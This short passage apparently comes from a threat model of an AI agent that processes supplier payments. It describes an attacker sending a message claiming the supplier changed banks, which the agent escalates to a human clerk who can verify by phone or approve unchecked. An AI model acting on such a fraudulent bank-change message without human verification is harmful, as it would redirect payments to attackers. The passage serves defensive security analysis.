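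The attacker's best remaining option is to write again and say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent has to pass the request to the clerk, who can either check it by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract or approve it without checking.
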